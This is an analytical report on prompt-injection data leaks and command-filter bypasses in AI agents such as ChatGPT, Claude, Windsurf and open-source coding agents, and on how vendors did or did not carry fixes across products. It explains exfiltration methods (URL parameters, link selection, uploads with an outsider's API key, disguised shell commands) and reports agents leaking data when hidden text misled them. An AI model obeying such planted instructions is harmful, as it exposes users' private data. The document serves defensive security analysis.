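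The claim that one change would "instantly" protect everyone downstream is too strong, because there would be a patch gap here as well. OX's largest figures, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, are weaker evidence than its demonstrations on live services. Downloading the SDK does not by itself make a product vulnerable, because the danger depends on whether outsiders can influence the configuration. OX also sells software that detects this pattern, so it has a commercial interest in the problem seeming large.

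The hardest case for either side is an application on the user's own computer, where no stranger is supposed to fill in the configuration. Windsurf, an AI code editor, let its agent edit the file that lists MCP servers. OX found that hidden instructions on a website could lead the agent to add an entry, which Windsurf then launched without asking the user. OX also considers Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable, but the attack on those required some action by the user.

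Windsurf could close this route without any change to the SDK by asking for approval before it launches a new server. The SDK receives the same text whether a command came from the user or from an agent that read a hostile page, so it can't distinguish the two. The maintainers are therefore right that the application has to act in this case. But every other application that lets an agent edit its own configuration needs the same approval step, and fixing Windsurf would not add it to them.

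## Case: link checks across ChatGPT's apps and agents

OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a website, as phone and desktop apps, and through agents that browse the web or read a user's email. Since April 2023, outside researchers have reported several ways for private data to leak from these products through a web address. OpenAI owns all the products, so it could have applied each fix wherever the same risk existed, but some products had no protection for months after another had received it, and others had only incomplete protection.

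### How a web address carries data out

When a browser loads a page or an image, it sends the full address to the site that hosts it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log these addresses. An address can also include data such as the words someone typed into a search box. If hidden text in a document leads a model to write private information into an address, whoever runs the site at that address can read the information once a program requests it.

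A person has to click an ordinary link to open it, but an app often fetches an image automatically to display it. A browsing agent can also open a page without a click. In both cases, the user may not notice.

Suppose a customer of the invented company asks its assistant to compare a supplier's report with the customer's own accounts. Even if all three tools checked folder access correctly, hidden text in the report could still cause figures from the accounts to leak, because the customer is allowed to open both files. Once the text has misled the model, the leak can only be stopped at the outgoing request. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attacker as needing both a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The repairs described here mostly restrict the sink.

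| Product | Reported | Repaired | Protection at the time of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website | April 2023 | December 2023, in part | Missing |
| ChatGPT for iOS | By December 2023 | Unclear | Missing |
| ChatGPT for macOS | June 2024 | September 2024 | Missing |
| The link check itself | October 2024 | Around August 2025 | Incomplete |
| Deep Research | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | Apparently missing |
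| ChatGPT with connected services | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Incomplete |

### The website's check and the apps without it

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the image problem to OpenAI in April 2023 and got little response. He also reported it to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw. According to his post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed Bing Chat in May by having the site instruct browsers not to load most images. OpenAI made its first repair seven months later.

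That repair was a link check called url_safe. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT website sent the image's address to an OpenAI server and loaded the image only if the server marked it safe. In the blog entry *21st December 2023*, Willison (2023) called the design "a bit weird" because OpenAI could simply have blocked all images from outside sites.

The iOS app did not make this request to the server, so it remained vulnerable to the original attack. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* warned at the time that OpenAI would have to add the check to each app separately. The Android app also lacked the check, as did the macOS app that OpenAI released in 2024.

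The flaw was more serious by then because OpenAI had given ChatGPT a memory that carries information from one conversation into later ones. A web page could plant an instruction in that memory, and the macOS app would then leak the current conversation and every later one. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* says that Rehberger told OpenAI in May 2024 that outsiders could plant memories, and that OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a demonstration of the whole leak. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September, in version 1.2024.247, about nine months after it had protected the website. The fix blocked the leak through images, but web pages could still plant memories.

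This is the clearest case among OpenAI's products of a fix failing to reach a sibling app. Before the macOS app was released, the flaw was public, the server that checked addresses already existed, and Rehberger had explained why other apps would lack the protection. OpenAI could have protected the app before release with what it already knew and had built.

### Checks in the app and checks on the server

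The 2023 link check was partly centralized. One OpenAI server evaluated the addresses, but each app had to request the result and act on it. If OpenAI improved the server's rules, every app that used the check would benefit immediately. An app that didn't use the check would not benefit until OpenAI released a version that did and users installed it.

Rehberger suggested that OpenAI run the check on its servers so that it would protect every app. The server could, for example, remove an unsafe image from an answer before sending the answer to any app. A new app would then be protected even if its developers didn't know about the check. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI had put the check in the app for speed, because ChatGPT displays an answer while the model is still producing it.

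Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reports that in 2025 the link check was no longer visible from the app. OpenAI may have moved it to the server, but the researcher could not confirm this from outside. A server check can also leave apps unprotected, because it covers only the requests that developers route through it.

### Exceptions in the link check

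Some data could leak even where ChatGPT used the check. In a quick test in December 2023, Rehberger tried 36 addresses on his own site, and the check accepted nine of them for no reason he could see. OpenAI had not published the check's criteria, so outsiders could learn them only by trial and error.

Rehberger reported more gaps in October 2024. The check treated some entire domains as safe, including one where anyone could rent storage and read the log of incoming requests. Some of these gaps were still open in 2025, when he used one to extract a user's recent chat history. The security company Tenable had reported a similar bypass in December 2024, and OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published its findings. Rehberger writes that changes around August 2025 stopped the attacks he had shown.

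The faulty rule was in the shared link check, so a product could use the check as intended and still leak. A search for apps that lacked the check would have missed this problem. But one repair to the rule could protect every product that relied on it, whereas the iOS and macOS apps each needed new code.

### ShadowLeak in Deep Research

Deep Research, launched in February 2025, is an agent that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a safety document published that month, states that OpenAI did not let the agent construct or visit arbitrary web addresses, to keep it from putting secrets, such as a password-like key, into them.

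The card also reports that, with OpenAI's safety measures in place, prompt injection attacks succeeded in at most 0.51% of text tests and 2.63% of tests that included other media. But these attacks were meant to change the agent's answer, for instance by making it advertise a website. The published results don't cover whether private data could leak.

Four months later, the security company Radware reported such a leak in *ShadowLeak*, which describes an agent connected to a user's Gmail account. The user only had to ask the agent to research the inbox. Hidden instructions in an email then made the agent take personal details from another message and include them in a request to an outside server. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a check that ran when an app displayed an image could not stop it, and security software on the user's network could not detect it.

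Radware found no restriction comparable to url_safe on the addresses that Deep Research could open. At first, the agent refused the researchers' direct requests and sometimes searched for a suspicious address online instead of opening it. These defences were inconsistent, and Radware's attack eventually succeeded 100% of the time. OpenAI's March 2026 post quotes an email with matching text and gives a success rate of 50%. The two companies may have tested different versions of the email or the agent, but even 50% would be a serious failure.

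Radware's finding is hard to reconcile with the system card. The card discusses malicious instructions that the agent finds online, while Radware's instructions arrived by email. OpenAI may have applied its restriction to web research but not to connected mailboxes. The restriction may also have been weaker than the card implied. From outside, the check seems more likely to have been missing than incomplete, but only OpenAI could confirm this.

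OpenAI fixed the flaw about seven weeks after the report, without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware's findings became public on 18 September (Paganini, 2025, *ShadowLeak*).

### ZombieAgent and the limits of the next rule

OpenAI then let ChatGPT open addresses only as given, without changing them or adding anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* presents this rule as a response to the ShadowLeak technique, which depended on adding private data to an address.

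Radware's *ZombieAgent* shows that the agent could leak information without breaking the rule. An outsider could supply a set of finished addresses, and the agent could convey information through its choice of which to open, without altering any of them. Radware demonstrated the leak in ChatGPT, both with Gmail connected and with a file the user had shared.

Rehberger had described the same weakness in December 2023, when he found that the original link check let data leak in small amounts over many requests. Radware reported ZombieAgent 21 months later. OpenAI could have tested its new rule against Rehberger's published bypass of the old one. Either it did not run that test, or it accepted the remaining risk.

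The attack could also persist through ChatGPT's memory, as in the macOS app. OpenAI had tried to keep memory and connected services apart within a conversation, but this protection was also incomplete because it worked only when they were used in one order. Radware used them in the other order to turn a single leak into a continuing one.

Bugcrowd, the company that handled the report for OpenAI, reproduced the leak within four days. OpenAI fixed it after 81 days, and Radware (2026) announced the findings on 8 January. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it gains from publicity about such flaws, but Bugcrowd's confirmation makes the central finding credible.

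### OpenAI's current rule

OpenAI's January 2026 post explains why the company rejected a simple list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. Frequent warnings about unlisted sites could also train people to click through without reading.

OpenAI instead keeps an index of addresses that its software has found on the public web without access to anyone's conversations. An agent may automatically open an address that exactly matches one in the index. Otherwise, the agent looks for another source or the user sees a warning. An address that someone has just invented to hold a user's private data is very unlikely to be in the index.

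According to the March 2026 post, this protection, now called Safe Url, also covers the Atlas browser and Deep Research. Canvas and ChatGPT Apps, which run small programs, take a similar approach by asking for consent when a program tries to communicate unexpectedly.

OpenAI aims only to prevent an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. It does not promise that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. Rehberger considers the rule a significant improvement, but which public addresses an agent visits can still reveal small amounts of data. He says OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its technical paper. He suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session. He also warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the rule and so may not use it in new products.

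ChatGPT continued to load some outside images automatically. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that Permiso Security had found ChatGPT fetching images from pages it had just summarised. Permiso was concerned about phishing, in which a fake message tricks the user. The finding does not show that private conversations leaked.

### Where the link check does not apply

A link check cannot stop data that leaves by another route. Check Point Research found such a route in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The model treated that environment as unable to send data out, so the user saw no warning. OpenAI closed the route on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News reported no evidence of malicious use.

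OpenAI has also added an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that removes many of the routes instead of judging each request. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off Deep Research. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations in February, and a June update extended it to personal accounts. Users who turn it on lose some of ChatGPT's most useful functions, and OpenAI says most people don't need it.

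Even Lockdown Mode does not cover every sibling tool. OpenAI's help page for the setting states that it does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent. In workspaces managed by an organisation, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. The page warns that data could still leave through those apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

Outside developers who build on OpenAI's models cannot assume that their products have ChatGPT's protections. *The Framing Gap* (2026) compared ChatGPT with a model accessed through an API, the interface developers use to put a model in their own software. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, though its true leak rate could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. The API model leaked in up to 100% of trials. The researchers could not tell whether the link check or something else had protected ChatGPT.

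They also tried to protect the acting model with written instructions. Forbidding it to reveal the secret "in any form" reduced leaks from 31.9% to zero, but the leak rate was 48.8% when the instructions named specific forbidden behaviours without that phrase. A developer who relies on such wording could undo the protection with a small edit, so an agent that handles private data also needs code that checks what it sends out.

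## Case: data leaks through Claude's upload and fetch tools

Anthropic limited where two of Claude's tools could send data. Code that Claude wrote and ran with one tool could, by default, contact only a short list of internet domains. The other tool, web_fetch, opens web pages but could not open addresses that Claude had made up. Between October 2025 and July 2026, outside researchers got private data out through both tools, each time by sending it to a destination that the limit allowed but an outsider controlled.

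| Public report | Product | Way out | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude's code-running tool | File upload | Closed the report as out of scope, then reversed that decision |
| 14 January 2026 | Cowork | File upload | Planned an update, and in May described a repair |
| 18 March 2026 | Claude.ai | File upload | Repair still under way, according to the researchers |
| 9 July 2026 | Claude.ai | Web page requests | Stopped the tool from following links |

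Anthropic heard about at least the last two flaws before the public did, so these dates don't show how quickly it responded.

### A permitted domain that holds other people's accounts

According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, the sandbox where Claude runs code had network access by default on certain plans. Anthropic named the default setting "Package managers only", after the services programmers use to install shared code. But Johann Rehberger, who had reported the ChatGPT image leak, found that the list of permitted domains also included Anthropic's own API.

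Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that this mattered because the API's file storage service puts each file in the account whose key accompanies the request. That key did not have to belong to the person using Claude. If hidden text in a document led Claude to upload a file with an outsider's key, the file went to the outsider's account. In Rehberger's demonstration, the file contained the user's most recent conversation.

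The invented company could make the same mistake with its document importer. Suppose a rule lets the importer contact only the company's own servers, which store files for every customer. The rule would still allow an upload to the account of a customer who has hidden instructions in a report.

### A report closed within an hour

Anthropic already knew that data could leak in this general way. When it launched Claude's file-creation feature in September 2025, it warned that someone could hide instructions in files or websites to trick Claude into "reading and/or leaking sensitive data" (reported in Underhill, 2025, *Claude's File Feature Poses Security Risks*). Anthropic did not mention the upload service in the quoted warning.

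Rehberger reported that route on 25 October through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other organizations. An hour later he got a reply saying the issue was out of scope because it concerned model safety. OpenAI had given much the same reason in 2024 for closing his report about ChatGPT's memory. By 30 October Anthropic had reversed the decision, which it blamed on a "process hiccup", and confirmed that researchers should report such leaks.

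The first classification was wrong, and this mattered in practice because it treated the model's judgement as the thing to fix. Claude refused many of Rehberger's attempts, partly because a visible key looked suspicious, but he eventually got past the refusals. He proposed that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, a restriction that would not depend on the model.

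The route remained open after Anthropic accepted the report. Anthropic's documentation advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Users could also turn off network access. Rehberger pointed out that people might reasonably assume "Package managers only" is safe.

Anthropic's own data give reason to doubt that users will catch problems by watching. *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Permission requests at least make the agent wait for an answer, whereas someone who has only read a general warning must notice the problem unprompted while the code is running.

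### The same route in Cowork

In January 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs on the user's computer and can open a folder the user selects. Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the real one. PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days after the launch, going by the 14 January date of Willison's (2026) blog entry about it.

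PromptArmor, a security company, hid instructions in a document that a user might find online. When the user asked Cowork to analyse some property files, Cowork uploaded one to the researchers' account without asking for approval. This demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a separate test, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records by the same route, so choosing a better model did not reliably prevent the leak.

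PromptArmor writes that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's flaw but not fixed it. Cowork's leak therefore came from a known risk that Anthropic carried into a new product, not from a failed fix. A regression test would not have helped, because there was no fix to test. A review of open reports against Claude's existing tools could have caught the flaw before launch. Anthropic had had about 11 weeks since Rehberger's report, which also suggested a fix.

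Anthropic had warned Cowork users about "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection" and advised them not to give Cowork access to sensitive files. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their desktops, and agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to recognise such actions. The warning disclosed the risk, but users who followed it strictly would have had to give up much of what the product was for.

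Two days after PromptArmor's report, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's virtual machine and change how it interacted with the API. Apostol places Rehberger's October finding in Claude Code, but the finding concerned the code-running tool in the Claude chat product, which is where the route turned up next.

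### Claude.ai again, five months after the first report

*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) described three flaws that the security company Oasis found in Claude.ai and a related Anthropic website. The first let an outsider hide instructions in a link that opens a new chat with text already filled in. The second let a link that seemed to lead to Anthropic's site send the visitor elsewhere. The third was the upload route, which Oasis used to extract material from a user's earlier conversations. The attack needed no connected services or MCP servers.

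Anthropic fixed the hidden-instruction flaw before Oasis published. But attackers who could get instructions to Claude by other means, such as a document, could still use the upload route to take data out. Luz wrote that Anthropic was still addressing the other two flaws. Oasis sells products for controlling AI agents' access, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but Rehberger and PromptArmor had already demonstrated the same upload route.

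By publication, 144 days had passed since Rehberger's report. There is no public record of a repair to Claude.ai's upload route in that time, so the simplest explanation is that Anthropic had not yet made one. A failed repair or a regression is possible, but no evidence supports either.

By then, Anthropic also had its own evidence. In a February exercise, one of its researchers persuaded an employee to run a prompt in Claude Code containing an instruction to send secret credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so this was a harder case for the model than hidden text in a document. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the leak.

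### Checking whose key it is

In its May account, Anthropic described the Cowork leak under the heading "Risk we missed" and explained the fix. Traffic from the virtual machine to Anthropic's API now passes through a proxy, a program that inspects requests. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the temporary credential issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an outsider's key. Rehberger had suggested a very similar fix in October. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material for the code, which suggests that the engineers looked beyond the reported route.

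Anthropic credits the discovery to an unnamed "third-party disclosure". The details match PromptArmor's report, and Willison (2026) identified the flaw as the one he had covered in January. "Missed" is a fair description of Cowork's design, but Anthropic as a company already knew of the risk, since it had accepted Rehberger's report before Cowork existed. The people who built Cowork may never have seen that report, or they may have decided that a preview could launch with a warning, but Anthropic doesn't say which in its account.

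Beyond the repair itself, Anthropic changed how it views its list of permitted domains. It had treated the list as a set of safe destinations, but now regards each entry as permission to use every function at that domain, including uploads to strangers' accounts. Oasis's tests show why the function matters. Luz (2026) explains in *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* that the researchers first considered sending the data to Claude as a message from their own account. This was useless for stealing data because Anthropic doesn't let account holders read such messages back, but another function at the same domain worked well.

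A search based on the broader description would cover more than Anthropic's API. Rehberger had warned that other permitted domains might allow similar leaks, and Anthropic did not describe a review of those domains in its account.

Claude had sometimes noticed the key in Rehberger's experience, which casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that the model could not have helped in this incident because there was nothing unusual for it to notice. The better argument for the proxy is that models notice signs of an attack inconsistently. Anthropic reports that in a test of resistance to prompt injection, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

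Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not tell an upload by Cowork from one by any other customer's software. The repair therefore did not automatically protect Claude.ai, which runs code in separate containers on Anthropic's infrastructure. Similarly, each app had to adopt ChatGPT's link check. Anthropic controls Claude.ai's containers, so it could add an equivalent check there without waiting for users to update, but Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether it did. Oasis still described the remaining flaws as "currently being addressed" when it updated its page on 27 May, though that wording may date from March.

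### Why the fetch tool refused invented addresses

The fetch tool had a more precise limit from the start. Anthropic released it to developers in September 2025 with a rule that Claude could not construct web addresses. Willison (2025) quotes the documentation, which allowed only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results.

This rule blocks the common leak in which a model adds private data to an address, as in ShadowLeak, because the resulting address has never appeared in the conversation. Ordinary code enforces the rule, so it holds even when hidden text has misled the model. Willison tried the consumer version of Claude and found the same restriction.

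Anthropic had also considered how its tools might work together. It blocked the fetch tool from opening addresses produced by the code-running tool. But the code-running tool could still send data out through the upload service, where the fetch tool's rule did not apply.

Oasis's researchers exploited that difference. They first considered the fetch tool but found it unsuitable, partly because Claude refused suspicious addresses, and then turned to the upload service. Luz attributes the refusals to Claude's safety training, whereas Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed rule. Either way, the fetch tool's restrictions did not protect the user's conversations, because the upload service could still send them out.

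Anthropic warned developers that the rule still left a "residual risk" and recommended the tool only for trusted environments or data that wasn't sensitive. Willison noted that many applications paste outside text into what the model receives as the user's message. An address written by a stranger would then count as one supplied by the user.

### The exception for links

The rule had one more exception, which let Claude browse from page to page. Paul (2026) reported in *The Memory Heist* that the tool would also open any address linked from a page it had already fetched. A website's operator chooses which links appear on it. If the operator can also influence which links Claude follows, the sequence of requests can reveal information about the user, even though Claude never composes an address.

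Paul showed that this could leak a user's name, employer and home town from Claude's memory of past conversations. He needed a believable pretext, because Claude treated cruder attempts as suspicious. The route carried far less data than the upload service, which accepted whole files, but it worked in an ordinary chat without running code, and the visible conversation looked harmless.

Willison (2026) called the exception a loophole in a design he had admired. But Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web fetch tool* lists earlier fetch results among the permitted sources, in a sentence Willison had quoted in September 2025. The tool correctly followed a rule that allowed too much.

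Rehberger described the same type of weakness in ChatGPT in 2023, and Radware's ZombieAgent report did so again six months before Paul's report. ChatGPT is another company's product, but someone who described the root cause as "an outsider supplies the choices and can see which one the agent makes" would have had good reason to check link-following too.

According to Willison, Anthropic said it had already identified the problem and did not pay Paul a bounty, which companies offer for reports of new flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* also reports that Anthropic already knew. If so, the leak was another known risk in a live product, but it isn't public when Anthropic found the flaw, so outsiders can't tell whether it had left the flaw open for days or months.

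By 15 July Anthropic had removed the tool's ability to follow links found in pages it had fetched. Unlike the earlier cautions to users and developers, this was a repair. It also went further than trying to recognise suspicious pages, because it removed the outsider's control over which addresses the tool fetched next. The drawback is that Claude can no longer move freely through a site unless the user or a search has supplied its pages.

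Willison does not distinguish in his account between the consumer app and the version that developers use, so it is unclear whether both lost the exception. Developers can also turn on a setting that stops the tool from opening addresses that appear only in the results of their own tools, and they can restrict the tool to a list of domains. Willison cautioned in September 2025 that choosing domains that can't leak data is "a tricky proposition". Six weeks later, Rehberger reported a leak through one of Anthropic's own domains.

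## Case: one flaw in rival coding agents

OpenAI and Anthropic could each order a repair across their own products, but nobody can order one across competing companies. Several times in 2026, the same flaw appeared in rival companies' coding agents, which read and edit software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Each company had to learn of the flaw and write its own repair, and some did not.

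### Why a filter can approve a dangerous command

A coding agent usually passes its commands to a shell, a program that runs text commands. These commands can do anything the user's account allows, including deleting files or reading stored passwords. Many agents therefore check each command against a list of dangerous patterns. If the command matches one, the agent blocks it or asks the user for approval.

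But the shell changes the text before running it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and sometimes runs one command to work out part of another. A filter that checks the original text can approve a command that becomes dangerous after these changes. The invented file reader has the same problem, since it checks a path before working out where the path leads.

Programmers have known about this weakness in shell filters for decades. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published on 30 June 2026, showed that it was still common in open-source agents. A longer list of patterns does not help much. The agent Hermes had 30, and all five general methods the researchers tried got past them.

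Some of these methods work without disguise, because ordinary programs can delete or overwrite files when given certain options. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) had already explained why such options are hard to filter. Blocking all options would break functions that users need, and blocking only the dangerous ones requires knowing every option of every permitted program.

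### The survey of eleven agents

Adversa AI first found the problem in Hermes, then chose ten more open-source agents that were popular in May 2026, judging by GitHub stars and community activity. All of them could run shell commands by default. This is a reasonable selection of widely used agents, but not a random sample of all coding agents.

The researchers ran each agent's own filter, if it had one, on disguised or unusual commands. They then ran the agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model and checked whether a harmful command had reached a test file. They found ten of the eleven agents affected, in four different ways.

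| How the agent limited commands | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the text with patterns | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Almost every test command got through |
| Split the command into parts, then compared them with patterns | Cline (optional setting), Roo Code | 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 got through |
| Asked the user to approve commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection with approval turned off |
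| Ran commands in a disposable container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | No protection with the container turned off |
| Split the command into parts and examined what the shell would do with them | Continue | None of 21 got through without a request for permission |

The count of ten depends on whether a risky optional setting is enough to make an agent "affected". OpenHands and SWE-agent are on the list because users can turn off the container that keeps commands away from the rest of the computer. Continue's command-line version also has a risky option, which runs commands automatically. With it on, 18 of 24 harmful commands ran or would have run. If such options are enough, all eleven agents were affected. Adversa AI left Continue off the list because Continue's list of forbidden commands still blocked the other six.

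If only default settings count, the number falls below ten. The containers protected two agents, and three others asked the user first. However, a hostile project could include a settings file that made Aider run a command without asking. The researchers acknowledge that an attack usually needs automatic running to be on, but point out that this is normal on systems that test software with nobody present to answer questions.

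An attack also requires the model to issue the harmful command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused direct requests to run a destructive command, but it often issued the same command when a project file or tool result presented it as routine work. Results might differ with another model, but the weakness in the filters would remain.

### What Continue did differently

Continue splits a command the same way the shell does, so extra quotation marks cannot hide a program's name. It also applies its rules to commands nested inside other commands. It asks the user if a command contains variables or sends text to another program that would run it as code. It blocks a short list of destructive commands regardless of the user's settings.

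Continue prompts the user when it can't determine what a command will do, so it doesn't have to recognise every dangerous command. It still misses some cases, including certain nested commands inside quotation marks and many unusual program options.

But Continue also asks about many harmless commands. People tend to approve such requests without much thought, as Anthropic's 93% approval rate suggests, or turn the prompts off. Continue's developers relaxed the rule for unattended use. The editor extension always asks when the evaluator requires permission, while the command-line version ignores that result in automatic mode. The two versions therefore had different protection, even though Continue was the most resistant agent in the survey.

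Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could copy Continue's design in two days. The company sells AI security services and hopes "passes GuardFall" will become a recognised standard, so it gains if developers take the problem seriously. The report's main finding is fairly easy to check, because the agents' code is public and the researchers recorded which versions they tested. But the report includes no replies from the developers, so it does not show which of them accept the finding or have changed their filters.

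The survey left out closed-source products such as Cursor and Claude Code, though its researchers expect the same weaknesses there. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* gives some support for this. It describes research on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex running in their makers' own GitHub repositories, in which researchers got past Gemini CLI's command restrictions and used a prompt injection to run code through Claude Code.

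Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no user is present, even though the change could break existing setups. Anthropic released several patches before assigning a CVE number. The first patch may have been incomplete, or the researchers may have kept finding separate problems.

### Plugin4Shell: the same missing check in four products

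Coding agents can also install plugins, add-ons that bundle instructions and tools. A plugin's owner could change it after a security team has reviewed it, so the marketplaces that list plugins can "pin" each one to a single version of its code. The pin is a 40-character identifier, and the agent should install exactly that version.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code, which would run with the user's permissions. The agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

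The researchers call the flaw "zero-click" because users who have installed a plugin need not do anything further. An attacker would first have to control the plugin's repository, for example by stealing a maintainer's account. This is plausible, since earlier research by AIR describes the hijacking of 925 agent skills, which are packaged instructions, through the repositories behind them. That hijacking also makes it hard to accept AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell is the first supply chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says customers using them were unaffected.

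Gemini CLI had the flaw at a different step. It fetched the correct version, but could then switch to other code before installing the plugin. A search for the exact steps the other three agents used might have missed this. Comparing the code with the pin after installation would catch the problem in all four agents. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line.

The marketplaces could not make this repair because the agent installs the plugins. They could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain code hosts, but that would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI's users.

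### Two fixes, one refusal and no advisories

AIR told all four companies in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared the researchers' account with the companies' public pages in late September.

| Product | Company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | OpenAI | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
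| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Declined to fix it because the product is being retired |

Microsoft's position is the hardest to explain, since two rivals had shown that a fix was practical. GitHub's documentation describes a pinned plugin as unaffected by later changes in its repository. A Copilot customer who relied on that description would have had no reason to take further precautions.

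Google moved consumer users from Gemini CLI to its newer Antigravity CLI in June and confirmed in August that it would not patch the older product, so anyone still using Gemini CLI remains exposed. Antigravity CLI is not one of the four agents AIR names, but that doesn't show that anyone tested it for the same mistake.

The companies that fixed the flaw did little to publicise it. OpenAI's list of changes mentions verifying plugin versions. None of the nine items in Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 is about the check. Digital Matters cites a report that, as of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the four companies had published an advisory.

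Anthropic had a good reason to stay quiet in June, because a clear description of its fix could have shown attackers what to try against the other three products. That reason largely disappeared when AIR published. Claude Code and Codex users had to install an update, so the CVE rules favoured disclosure.

The lack of notices matters for other companies too. If the invented company had been building its own plugin installer that summer, Anthropic's release notes would not have warned that company's developers to check the installed version. Unless someone contacted them privately, they would have had to wait for AIR's report three months later.

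A shared standard may help. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a common plugin format, which GitHub had published on 6 August with AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. Google joined as a core maintainer the same day. So three of the four companies AIR had warned were already working together on plugins before the flaw became public.

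The standard lets developers build a plugin once and use it in any compatible agent, so a malicious plugin could reach more products. The standard's maintainers could reduce that risk by requiring agents to verify pinned versions and by providing a test. That requirement would apply only to products that adopt the standard, and the announcement does not name Anthropic.

### Links, planted programs and Git settings

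Plugin4Shell was one of several flaws that researchers found across rival products that year. In July, the security company Wiz disclosed another, GhostApproval. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a way around the user's approval. The flaw involved symbolic links, the same kind of folder entry that had defeated the MCP filesystem server's folder check a year earlier.

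Hyrax (2026) lists the six products as Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Windsurf and Google's Antigravity. An agent could appear to be editing a file inside the project while changing one elsewhere on the computer. Several of the products made the change before showing the user any request to confirm it.

Anthropic had particular reason to look for this problem because it started the MCP project. The filesystem server and Claude Code do different jobs, so the old fix might not have transferred directly. But a test of whether a tool follows a link out of its permitted folder could have applied to both.

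Hyrax also describes binary planting, in which an outsider places a program where the agent will run it by mistake. The security company Mindgard disclosed a case in Cursor on 15 July. Cymulate, which had found the filesystem server's flaws, separately found the same type of attack in GitHub Copilot CLI, Gemini CLI and Codex.

The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported in September that eight further flaws in how seven agents handled Git settings let someone else's project run commands on the user's computer. Four remained unpatched at publication.

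### Which warnings reach which products

The right kind of warning depends on how the products came to share the flaw. If they use the same maintained library, as with MCP's software kits, one advisory can reach every company that keeps an accurate list of the libraries its products use.

Inherited code is harder to track. A company may copy another product's code and then develop it separately, as Apple and Microsoft did with Adobe's font software. The original developer's advisory may name only the original product, and an automatically generated list of libraries may leave out copied and modified code. The company that made the copy is in the best position to track it by recording which version it started from, following security changes to the original, and checking whether each one applies to its own code.

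Anysphere built Cursor, a code editor with a coding agent, from the open-source code of Microsoft's editor VS Code, so a flaw in VS Code may also be in Cursor. Microsoft can fix the flaw in VS Code, but only Anysphere can release the fix to Cursor's users.

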